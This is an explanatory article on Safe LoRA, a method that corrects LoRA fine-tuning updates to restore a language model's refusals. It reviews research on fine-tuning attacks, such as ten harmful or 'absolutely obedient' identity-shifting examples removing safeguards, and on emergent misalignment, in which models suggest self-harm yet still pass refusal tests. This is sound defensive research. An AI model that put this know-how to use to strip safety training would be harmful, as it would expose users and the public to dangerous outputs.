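# Safe LoRA: projecting fine-tuning updates to preserve a language model's safety training

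## Why can fine-tuning undo a model's safety training?

Safe LoRA repairs a language model that has lost some of its safety training during later training. It corrects some of the changes that the later training made to the model's weights, and it needs no new data or further training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan and IBM Research introduced the method in *Safe LoRA* (2024), a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

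A large language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. This training doesn't teach it to refuse requests. Developers therefore train it further, using example answers and rewarding the answers that people prefer, until it follows instructions and refuses requests for help with things like malware or fraud. The result is the aligned model, which usually has "Chat" or "Instruct" in its name. Meta released both the base and aligned versions of its Llama 2 models, so anyone can compare Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat weight by weight.

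Many users then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, to make it do something more specific, such as summarise dialogues in a house style. Their data usually has nothing to do with safety, but the training adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals.

### LoRA

Adjusting all of a model's billions of weights takes a lot of hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it at Microsoft. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns a separate update ΔW, which has to be the product of two thin matrices:

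W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number the user picks before training. B starts at zero, so ΔW does too, and training begins from the unmodified model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Hsu and colleagues use rank 8 and adapt the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism in each layer. Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so they adapt 64 matrices and train about 4.2 million numbers in a model of nearly seven billion.

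A low rank limits the number of directions in which an update can act, but not how far it can go in any of them. Hu and colleagues also found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3 to learn a task. There is therefore no reason to expect LoRA's low rank to protect refusals. However, LoRA keeps the update ΔW separate from W₀ until the two are added together, so a repair method can inspect or change the update by itself before then.

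### The 2023 finding

A result from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, prompted Safe LoRA. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, then gave each 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

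| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The harmful examples paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. Fine-tuning on ten of them cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service and took five training steps on Llama. The identity-shifting examples contained nothing harmful, but they taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to open every answer with a promise to comply. Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers that a well-meaning developer might use, did less damage to safety, though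 still a good deal. With Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models less safe.

Both models are long out of date, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. But the attack with harmful examples has also worked on later models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated it with LoRA on six newer checkpoints from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi lines. All six refused more than 90% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and almost none after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

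Results for fine-tuning on ordinary data have been less consistent. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples can raise the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer from near zero to as much as 85.7%. However, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that benign fine-tuning sometimes leaves safety unchanged or improves it. It is safest to assume that harmful fine-tuning will almost certainly weaken a model's safety training, and that the risk from benign fine-tuning depends on the model and the task.

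### Why so little training is enough

One explanation for why a handful of fine-tuning examples can undo safety training is that the training is shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that their predictions differ mainly for the first few tokens. Forcing the Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, aligned models that had to continue from the opening tokens of a harmful answer went on to produce harmful text more than half the time.

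If a refusal depends on its opening words, fine-tuning can undo it by changing little more than how the response begins. In the same experiments, training on 100 harmful examples changed the predictions for those first tokens most, and the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. This dependence on the opening words would also explain why the identity-shifting attack works, since its examples taught the model little besides starting its responses obligingly.

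In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama-2-Chat models by how much they matter for refusing harmful requests and how much they matter for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered only for refusal. Deleting them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% and left general ability mostly intact.

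Wei and colleagues tried freezing those weights, but this protected only against light fine-tuning, possibly because heavier training builds new routes around them. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with whole layers. They found the depth at which they could restore refusal in an attacked model, froze everything up to that depth (18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B) and attacked again. The refusal rate still fell to between 0 and 1%. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has a separate place in the weights at all. This matters for Safe LoRA, which assumes that one can isolate a safety-related part of the space of possible weights.

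The third explanation is that fine-tuning lets the model slide back towards its base version. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, and derive that when a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pre-training data is orders of magnitude larger than safety data, so the model's fit to the safety data worsens by far the most. The derivation is considerably idealised, since it assumes the model compresses all the datasets jointly, whereas real training uses them one after another. But in the team's experiments, as one would expect, aligned behaviour declines quickly under further fine-tuning, then much more slowly once the model is close to its pre-training behaviour.

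Of these accounts, elasticity is closest to Safe LoRA, which uses the difference between aligned and base weights as its guide to what safety training did. But Ji and colleagues study what models output, and a model can come to behave like its base version without its weights moving back along the line they followed during safety training. A method that works on weights needs them to move back at least roughly along that line.

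The three explanations are compatible, and more recent work has narrowed down what fine-tuning damages. Models seem to keep the ability to recognise a harmful request. Guo and colleagues read out a model's internal state layer by layer after benign fine-tuning and found that the signal for refusing still builds up, but a signal for complying now overtakes it. *DataShield* (2026) likewise reports that benignly fine-tuned models still separate harmful from harmless requests but have become more compliant. Lee and colleagues found that base models without safety training separate the two kinds of request nearly as well. So the recognition probably comes from pre-training, and safety training adds the step from recognising to refusing, which fine-tuning then breaks.

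Guo and colleagues also tested whether the harm from benign data comes from a few unusual examples that conflict with the safety training. Examples chosen at random, or for conflicting least, did about as much damage as those that conflicted most. This makes it less likely that cleaning the data would solve the problem.

### Who does the fine-tuning

How much a defence can achieve depends on who it is up against. The easiest case is a customer whose data is harmful by accident, either because a few bad examples slipped in or because ordinary data had unexpected side effects. This customer wants a safe model and will accept any repair that does not hurt performance on the task. Someone who downloads a ready-made LoRA update from a public hub is in a similar position. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such shared updates as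 one of the main routes for attack, but the person who installs one has good reason to want it checked.

A customer may also attack a model on purpose through a provider's fine-tuning service. The provider keeps the weights, trains on the customer's data and gives access only to the finished model, so it can apply a defence that the customer cannot remove. But the customer chooses the data, and can do so with the defence in mind. Screening uploads is a weak safeguard. In 2023, OpenAI's check flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted.

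In the layer-freezing experiment, freezing kept Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate at 74 to 92% when 5% of the training data was harmful, but the rate was only 8 to 14% when 15% was harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data has a little accidental contamination, but not against anyone who can choose how much of the data is harmful.

Finally, an attacker may have the model's weights, as anyone can with an open model like Llama. No repair applied after fine-tuning can stop this attacker, who can skip it or undo it with more training.

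### How researchers measure the damage

The harmfulness score, also used in the 2023 experiments, is one of three measures that recur in the tests of Safe LoRA. A judge model rates each answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and the score is the average rating. The percentages in the table above instead show the share of answers rated 5.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Papers differ in how they detect a refusal. Hsu and colleagues search the answer for set phrases and count the attack as a success if they find none. Their list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "Hello!". An answer that explains how to commit fraud and mentions that fraud is illegal would therefore count as a refusal, and a string of nonsense would count as a successful attack. Other teams use a judge model instead, which makes rates from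 different papers hard to compare. An answer without a refusal is also not always harmful. When Lee and colleagues checked refusals against a separate safety classifier on about 91,000 answers, the two disagreed on about one in ten. In most of these cases, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but the classifier rated it safe.

Utility is how well the model does the task it was fine-tuned for. For dialogue summaries, Hsu and colleagues measure the overlap in words between the model's summary and a reference summary. When the fine-tuning data has no particular task, they use MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and GPT-4 scores the model's answers from 1 to 10. A defence has to do well on both utility and safety, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

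Both safety measures rest on plainly harmful requests, which can miss one kind of damage. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. The team first reported this effect in 2025 as emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that suggests self-harm in answer to an everyday lifestyle question, and notes that later studies produced the effect in models of half a billion weights, with rank-1 LoRA updates. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that such a model can still refuse direct requests for something harmful. A provider who tested it with only the 330 requests might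 well find its refusals intact and miss the misalignment.

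## How does Safe LoRA correct a fine-tuned model?

Safe LoRA is applied after fine-tuning. It measures how closely each LoRA update matches the change that turned the base model into the aligned model, and it alters the updates that match poorly. The calculation is short, but it is unclear whether that change is a good guide to safety.

### The algorithm

The user first computes the alignment matrix V for each adapted matrix, by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

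V = W_aligned − W_base

Hsu and colleagues call adapted matrices "layers", so their counts for Llama-2-7B are out of 64. From V, the user forms the fast operator C:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying the update ΔW by C gives a new matrix CΔW of the same shape. A similarity score s then compares the two:

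s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩_F / (‖ΔW‖_F × ‖CΔW‖_F)

The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. If we treat each matrix as one long list of numbers, s is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It equals 1 when C changes only the size of the update, and falls toward 0 as C turns the update further. It can't be negative, because VVᵀ never reverses a direction.

If s is below the threshold τ, the user replaces ΔW with CΔW, and otherwise keeps ΔW unchanged. Alternatively, the user can choose a number K and replace the K updates with the lowest scores. Since ΔW = BA, CΔW = (CB)A, so the user only needs to overwrite B with CB. The result is still an ordinary LoRA update of the same rank, and the model runs no slower.

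The same correction works after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights directly. W_start is the aligned model's weight matrix before fine-tuning and W_tuned is the same matrix afterwards:

W_corrected = W_start + C(W_tuned − W_start)

### What the user needs

The calculation requires the weights of the base and aligned models, but no data or training. Hsu and colleagues report that computing C takes 0.0086 seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The program can keep the alignment matrices on disk and load them one at a time.

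If no base model is available, the Safe LoRA paper suggests making a substitute by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful data until it loses its safeguards. In a test on a model fine-tuned only on harmful examples, correction with the substitute gave harmfulness scores very close to those from correction with the official base model.

Choosing τ is harder. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for Llama-2-7B-Chat when they mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 dialogue summaries, and this replaced 7 of the 64 updates. They replaced 18 when 30% of the data was harmful, 34 when half of it was, and all 64 when all of it was. A user who doesn't know how much of the data is harmful can't use this pattern to choose τ, and would have to try several thresholds and test the model each time. Those tests do require data.

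A threshold that works well for one model may not suit another. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who propose a gentler correction in *CSULoRA*, note that the released Safe LoRA code has a default threshold of 0.5. They also tried 0.35, which replaced very few updates and made almost no difference.

Hsu and colleagues use a different measure to justify replacing all the updates for the purely harmful dataset. It is based on the distance between ΔW and CΔW, and a lower value means they are further apart. The measure is 0.80 for Alpaca, 0.73 for the summaries with harmful examples and 0.45 for the purely harmful data. But a larger update increases the distance even if its direction is the same, so the low value might mean only that training on harmful data moved the weights further.

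### A worked example

A two-by-two case shows what C does. Suppose safety training changed a weight matrix by

V = diag(1, 0.1)

which means 1 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So V is strong in the first output direction and weak in the second. Its Frobenius norm is √1.01, or about 1.005, which gives

C ≈ diag(0.995, 0.00995)

Now take an update whose first column is (0.1, 1) and whose second column is zero. Most of it lies in the direction where V is weak. Multiplying by C turns the first column into about (0.0995, 0.00995). The similarity is

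s ≈ 0.0199 / (1.005 × 0.1) ≈ 0.20

At τ = 0.35, the user replaces the update with its projection, which reduces the norm from about 1.005 to about 0.1. The part along V's strong direction barely changes, while the part along the weak direction shrinks by a factor of 100.

C is not a true projection. A projection keeps the part of a matrix that lies in certain directions and removes the rest, so it multiplies each direction by either 1 or 0. C instead multiplies each output direction by σ²/‖V‖_F, where the singular value σ is V's strength in that direction. Because σ is squared, a tenfold difference between directions in V becomes a hundredfold difference in C. Hsu and colleagues do not derive these properties, but they follow from the formulas.

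The size of the replacement also depends on the size of V. If V were ten times smaller, C would be too, and the new update would have a norm of 0.01 instead of 0.1, but the similarity score would stay at 0.20. So V's overall size affects how much of a replaced update is left, but not which updates the user replaces. C's largest multiplier can never exceed V's largest singular value. Wherever that value is below 1, replacing an update shrinks it in every direction. Safe LoRA may therefore work mainly by shrinking updates, a possibility that later researchers have tested.

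A low score doesn't necessarily mean an update is harmful, either. If V were equally strong in every direction, C would only rescale updates, and every update would score 1. Scores can be low only where V is uneven, and the unevenness will vary between models and matrices. This may be one reason thresholds transfer badly.

The most awkward consequence is that C is the same for V and −V. In the example, an update with −1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere cancels the largest part of what safety training did. C only shortens this update slightly, so it scores exactly 1 and passes any threshold. If fine-tuning pulls the weights straight back towards the base model, as the elasticity account might suggest, the similarity test will not detect it.

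C also contains no information about V's input directions, which determine the inputs the changed weights respond to. An update that acts on quite different inputs can get a perfect score as long as it writes to the same output directions. CSULoRA, by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, uses both the input and output directions of V.

### The exact projector

Hsu and colleagues present C as a faster approximation of a textbook projection, the exact projector Ĉ:

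Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This projection keeps the part of an update that lies in the column space of V, the set of outputs that V can produce, and removes the rest. Computing it took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long as computing C. If those times are per matrix, as they seem to be, all 64 matrices would take a little over two minutes, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer C.

There is a more basic problem. The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. If V is square and invertible, the formula simplifies:

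Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. V can reach every output direction, so the projection removes nothing. In the worked example, Ĉ would give the update a score of 1 and leave it unchanged. If V is not invertible, neither is VᵀV, and the formula cannot be evaluated.

Hsu and colleagues report that Ĉ restores safety almost as well as C does, although in theory it should do nothing for this model. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the harmfulness score was 4.66 without a correction, 1.055 with C and 1.18 with Ĉ. The corresponding MT-Bench scores were 4.54, 6.34 and 5.96. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmfulness score was 1.05 with C and 1.06 with Ĉ. The paper reports slightly different figures for Safe LoRA in its main Alpaca test, so this comparison may have used different settings.

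The paper does not explain how an operator that should change nothing could have this effect. One possible cause is rounding error, because inverting VᵀV is unreliable when some of V's singular values are tiny, and the computed Ĉ could then be far from the identity. The program may also have used a substitute for the inverse that discards the smallest singular values, which would make Ĉ a projection onto only some of the directions. Both explanations are guesses. Whatever the cause, the projection in the paper's theory, as written, can't be what restored safety in this model.

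### Does the alignment matrix capture safety?

Hsu and colleagues justify using V by assuming that weight space is orderly enough for the subtraction that produces V to extract something related to safety. They hypothesise that LoRA updates make a model unsafe because they deviate from V. They argue that projecting an update puts it in the overlap between low-rank solutions to the user's task and weights that preserve safety. The corrected update does have low rank, but it is not guaranteed to still solve the task.

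Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that V includes all the instruction training as well as the safety training. Learning to answer questions at all may well account for more of V than learning to refuse a few of them.

In the experiment with a substitute base model, both models in the subtraction had already had instruction training, so the resulting V should have been more specific to safety. The results hardly changed. Perhaps both versions of V capture safety well enough, or perhaps V's contents don't matter much. The results are consistent with either explanation.

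*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tests the assumption more directly, on five models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers fully fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems to get a useful update, and separately on 4,000 harmful exchanges to get a harmful one. They then decomposed V into its singular directions, took the k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U_k, and projected both updates onto them:

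P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

If these directions are specific to safety, projecting a harmful update onto them should remove more of its effect than projecting it onto other directions. The researchers tested this with two controls that used the same number of directions. One used a random selection of V's own singular directions, and the other used the strongest directions of a random matrix. The table shows the results with half of the directions kept and the random matrix as the control. Accuracy is on grade-school maths problems, and harmfulness is the usual score from 1 to 5.

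| Model | Accuracy before → after fine-tuning | V's strongest directions | Random matrix | Harmfulness before → after fine-tuning | V's strongest directions | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
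| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

In all five models, V's strongest directions preserved more of both effects than random ones did. The differences in accuracy are only one to three points, so no single difference means much. But the harmful updates remained more harmful along V's strongest directions, which is the opposite of what the safety assumption predicts. All three sets of directions kept about the same share of the updates, so a larger share doesn't explain this result. The researchers conclude that any change along V's strongest directions has a large effect on behaviour, good or bad.

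With only 1% of the directions, Llama-2 7B's harmfulness fell to 1.81, close to its original 1.74. But accuracy also dropped to 21%, almost the same as before the maths training. Projection can therefore make a model safe again by removing nearly everything it learned from fine-tuning.

P_k keeps the strongest directions at full size and deletes the rest, whereas Safe LoRA's C rescales every direction and may shrink them all. The researchers also projected every matrix, without a similarity threshold, and used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. Because of these differences, their results don't show that Safe LoRA fails to restore safety, though they are evidence against the explanation for it.

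They also tried the reverse operation, removing V's strongest directions from an update trained on 80% maths and 20% harmful data. Compared with removing random directions, this lowered accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. Here too, they could not remove the harm without losing the benefit.

The researchers trained base models on safe answers only and repeated the tests, in case V was too broad and a difference based on safety training alone would work better. The results were similar, but the training had made those models only a little safer. Llama-2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version, so there was little safety in the weights to find. The findings also held when the researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

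Finally, they compared the updates' strongest directions without projecting anything. The harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with V. If there were a distinct safety region, the harmful update and V should overlap the most, because harmful fine-tuning and safety training should both act on that region, in opposite ways.

### Safety training with LoRA

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained LoRA updates for three instruction-following models on harmful requests paired with safe answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) from 18.3% to 0.45%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data stopped almost every jailbreak but reduced the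 MMLU score to 9.3%.

To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each safety update with the eight strongest of the original weights. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the highest similarity between any pair was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA updates for finance and coding overlapped with the original weights more than the safety updates did. The team concludes that LoRA puts safety in a nearly separate subspace, where it does not interfere with the model's other abilities.

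A low similarity is not very surprising, because almost any two directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For two random sets of eight directions, the highest similarity would be around 0.04. Even if a safety update avoids the eight strongest directions of the original weights, it can still share many of the thousands of others with ordinary abilities.

More importantly, Mou and colleagues did not examine V. They compared new safety updates with the existing weights of models that had already been through instruction and safety training. Their results suggest that a developer can add safety in a fairly separate form. Safe LoRA instead has to recover safety from the total difference between two released models, after a developer has trained many things together. The high overlap that Mou and colleagues found with full fine-tuning gives some reason to doubt that this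 is possible. A developer who trained safety as its own LoRA update could use that update as V, which would make the safety assumption easier to defend.

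## How well does Safe LoRA work, and is the projection the reason?

In the original paper's tests, Safe LoRA reversed most of the damage that harmful fine-tuning did to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the model kept almost all of its new skill. Results on other models were weaker, and later tests suggest that much of the effect comes from shrinking the updates.

### The original experiments

Hsu and colleagues trained their rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices on three datasets: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogue summaries with the same 100 harmful examples mixed in, and about 50,000 Alpaca instructions with nothing harmful added. They tested the models on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023.

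Each arrow in the table goes from the ordinary LoRA figure to the Safe LoRA figure. Utility is the MT-Bench score or, for summaries, the word-overlap measure Rouge-1.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate | Harmfulness score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.76% → 3.03% | 4.66 → 1.055 | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries + harmful examples | 45.45% → 8.79% | 2.63 → 1.297 | 50.66% → 49.79% |
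| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 86.67% → 6.67% | 2.25 → 1.09 | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.85% → 6.36% | 4.637 → 1.10 | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries + harmful examples | 20.61% → 10.30% | 1.65 → 1.268 | 49.37% → 49.04% |
| Gemma | Summaries + harmful examples | 93.33% → 32.42% | 3.803 → 2.209 | 49.95% → 46.49% |

The summaries are the best test because training on them taught the model a useful skill. Fine-tuning raised its Rouge-1 score by almost 17 points from the original Llama-2 model's 34%, and Safe LoRA lowered it by less than one point. With Safe LoRA, the attack success rate was 8.79%, slightly below the 9.70% measured after training on the summaries alone. Applying Safe LoRA to the model trained only on summaries reduced its attack success rate to 3.94% without making its summaries worse.

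Fine-tuning weakened Llama-3's safety less. Mixing harmful examples into the summaries raised its attack success rate to only 20.61%, and Safe LoRA halved that. After training on clean summaries, Safe LoRA lowered Rouge-1 by 1.4 points and barely changed the attack success rate (7.27% to 6.97%). The team left out Alpaca for this model because training on it at a suitable learning rate raised the attack success rate by only about 3%. On Gemma, Safe LoRA lowered Rouge-1 by 3.5 points, and the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful requests.

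Hsu and colleagues also tested SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, two defences that add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment also ties safe behaviour to a secret prompt. On Gemma, both did worse than Safe LoRA, with attack success rates of 90.61% and 50% respectively. On Llama-3, SafeInstr's attack success rates were lower than Safe LoRA's on both datasets, at 3.64% for the harmful examples and 8.48% for the summaries.

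Safe LoRA's biggest lead was on Alpaca, where the other two left the rate at 80% or more. But the team gave each of them only ten safety examples in every experiment, which is 0.02% of the Alpaca data. They note that SafeInstr's developers got their results with 3%, which would be about 1,500 examples here. Vaccine, which prepares a model before fine-tuning, left the rate above 80% in all four of its tests. On the summaries, that is far worse than using no defence, so the set-up may not have suited Vaccine.

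The team decided case by case how many updates to replace. For Llama-2 on the summaries, they chose 7 of the 64 updates by trying different thresholds and plotting harmfulness against Rouge-1. They seem to have used the same test questions for this choice as for the final results, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should.

On Llama-3, Safe LoRA replaced about 35% of the updates, or roughly 22 of 64. The paper attributes this to weaker safety training in Llama-3, although removing its safeguards with harmful examples required a learning rate 20 times higher. With purely harmful data, Safe LoRA replaced every update.

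### Problems with these experiments

The fall in attack success rate from 95.76% to 3.03% is the most impressive result but the least informative. The model learns nothing from the 100 harmful examples that a user would want to keep, so the user could delete the whole update and recover the original model. Safe LoRA's figures are almost identical to that model's, which are an attack success rate of 3.03%, a harmfulness score of 1.058 and an MT-Bench score of 6.31.

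On Llama-3, training on the harmful examples raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.05. When the team fully fine-tuned Llama-2 on the same examples, Safe LoRA again returned all three measures to about their original values. In each case, Safe LoRA seems to have removed nearly everything the model had learned, whether good or bad.

The summaries don't have this problem, but their baseline is unreliable. In the main experiment, where about 9% of the data was harmful, ordinary LoRA had an attack success rate of 45.45%. In a second experiment, which varied the share of harmful data, the rate was only 18.18% when 10% of the data was harmful, although Hsu and colleagues describe the settings as the same. Safe LoRA lowered this rate to 12%, an improvement of 6 points, compared with 37 in the main experiment.

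The paper also reports that replacing about 11% of the updates cut the harmfulness score by more than 2, which is impossible for a model that started at 2.63, because the lowest possible score is 1. The paper gives no ranges over repeated runs, so it's hard to know whether such discrepancies are mistakes or ordinary variation. The benefit is clearer when more of the data is harmful. Safe LoRA reduced the attack success rate from 66.67% to 8.79% when 30% of the data was harmful, and from 80.91% to 10.30% when half of it was. Rouge-1 changed by less than 1.5 points in both cases.

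Detecting refusals by set phrases also distorts some figures. Alpaca produced a much higher attack success rate than the summaries with harmful examples (86.67% against 45.45%) but a lower harmfulness score (2.25 against 2.63). Even if every refusal scored 1, the other Alpaca answers averaged only about 2.4 out of 5, so many of them must have been fairly harmless answers that contained none of the phrases. The harmfulness score, which fell from 2.25 to 1.09, is probably the better guide for Alpaca.

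Finally, the team didn't try deleting the seven low-scoring updates, or shrinking them without a projection. Either might have worked just as well.

### Tests on harmless data

Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council ran a broader test for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in June 2026. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with one to eight billion weights, on four harmless tasks with checkable answers: school maths problems, multiple-choice school science, harder science questions with reasoning, and true-or-false reading comprehension.

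They tried ranks of 16 and 64, adapted either the query and value matrices or all the linear layers, and tested each model after each of five passes through the data. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged the answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmfulness in this study is the percentage of answers Llama Guard flagged.

The team reported the most accurate version of each model for ordinary LoRA, and both the most accurate and the least harmful versions for Safe LoRA. The least harmful version was safer than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but this comparison favours Safe LoRA because the team didn't choose the LoRA version for safety. Comparing the most accurate versions, Safe LoRA was less harmful in 11 combinations and more harmful in five. It was also less accurate in 11. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy first and harmfulness second.

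| Model and task | Original model | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, school maths | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harder science | 26.1% / 9.4% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% | 46.3% / 6.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B, harder science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

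When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on school maths, Safe LoRA more than halved its harmfulness with almost no loss of accuracy. The least harmful version of the model was only slightly safer than this one, and it lost most of what the model had learned. Safe LoRA made Qwen-3-4B both safer and more accurate.

However, Safe LoRA made Qwen-3-8B worse on the harder science questions. Both versions of Safe LoRA were more harmful than ordinary LoRA, and the more accurate one was also more harmful than the original model. Ordinary LoRA had made this model slightly safer, so there was no damage to repair.

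According to the study, safety scores are also unreliable when answers are incoherent. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice or true-or-false questions often answered the safety prompts with a single letter or word too. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help hiding evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked the answer unsafe.

This probably explains much of Safe LoRA's largest apparent success, on Qwen-3-4B fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, where harmfulness fell from 48.7% to 5.8%. Safe LoRA made the answers more coherent, which helps the user, but Llama Guard would have counted this as an improvement in safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, alongside safety. If we leave out the two tasks with one-word answers, the most accurate version of Safe LoRA was less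 harmful than ordinary LoRA in six of eight combinations.

Safe LoRA also had mixed results after several rounds of training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They adapted 128 attention matrices at rank 16, applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5, and averaged the results over three task orders.

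On Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 5.8% to 38.3%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 20.3%. Fine-tuning also improved how the model handled harmless requests that sound dangerous, cutting its refusal rate from 72.4% to 11.1%, but Safe LoRA raised that rate to 43.7%. Both rates moved a little over halfway back to their original values, as one would expect if Safe LoRA were simply undoing part of the fine-tuning.

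On Mistral-7B, the same threshold did not help: the attack success rate was 72.4% with Safe LoRA and 69.6% without it. In a single rerun, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the threshold to 1, which replaces every update, and the rate fell from 77.5% to 50.4%. The original Mistral model's rate was 52.1%, so this drop too may come from undoing the fine-tuning. They did not measure how well the corrected models did their tasks.

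### Projection or shrinking?

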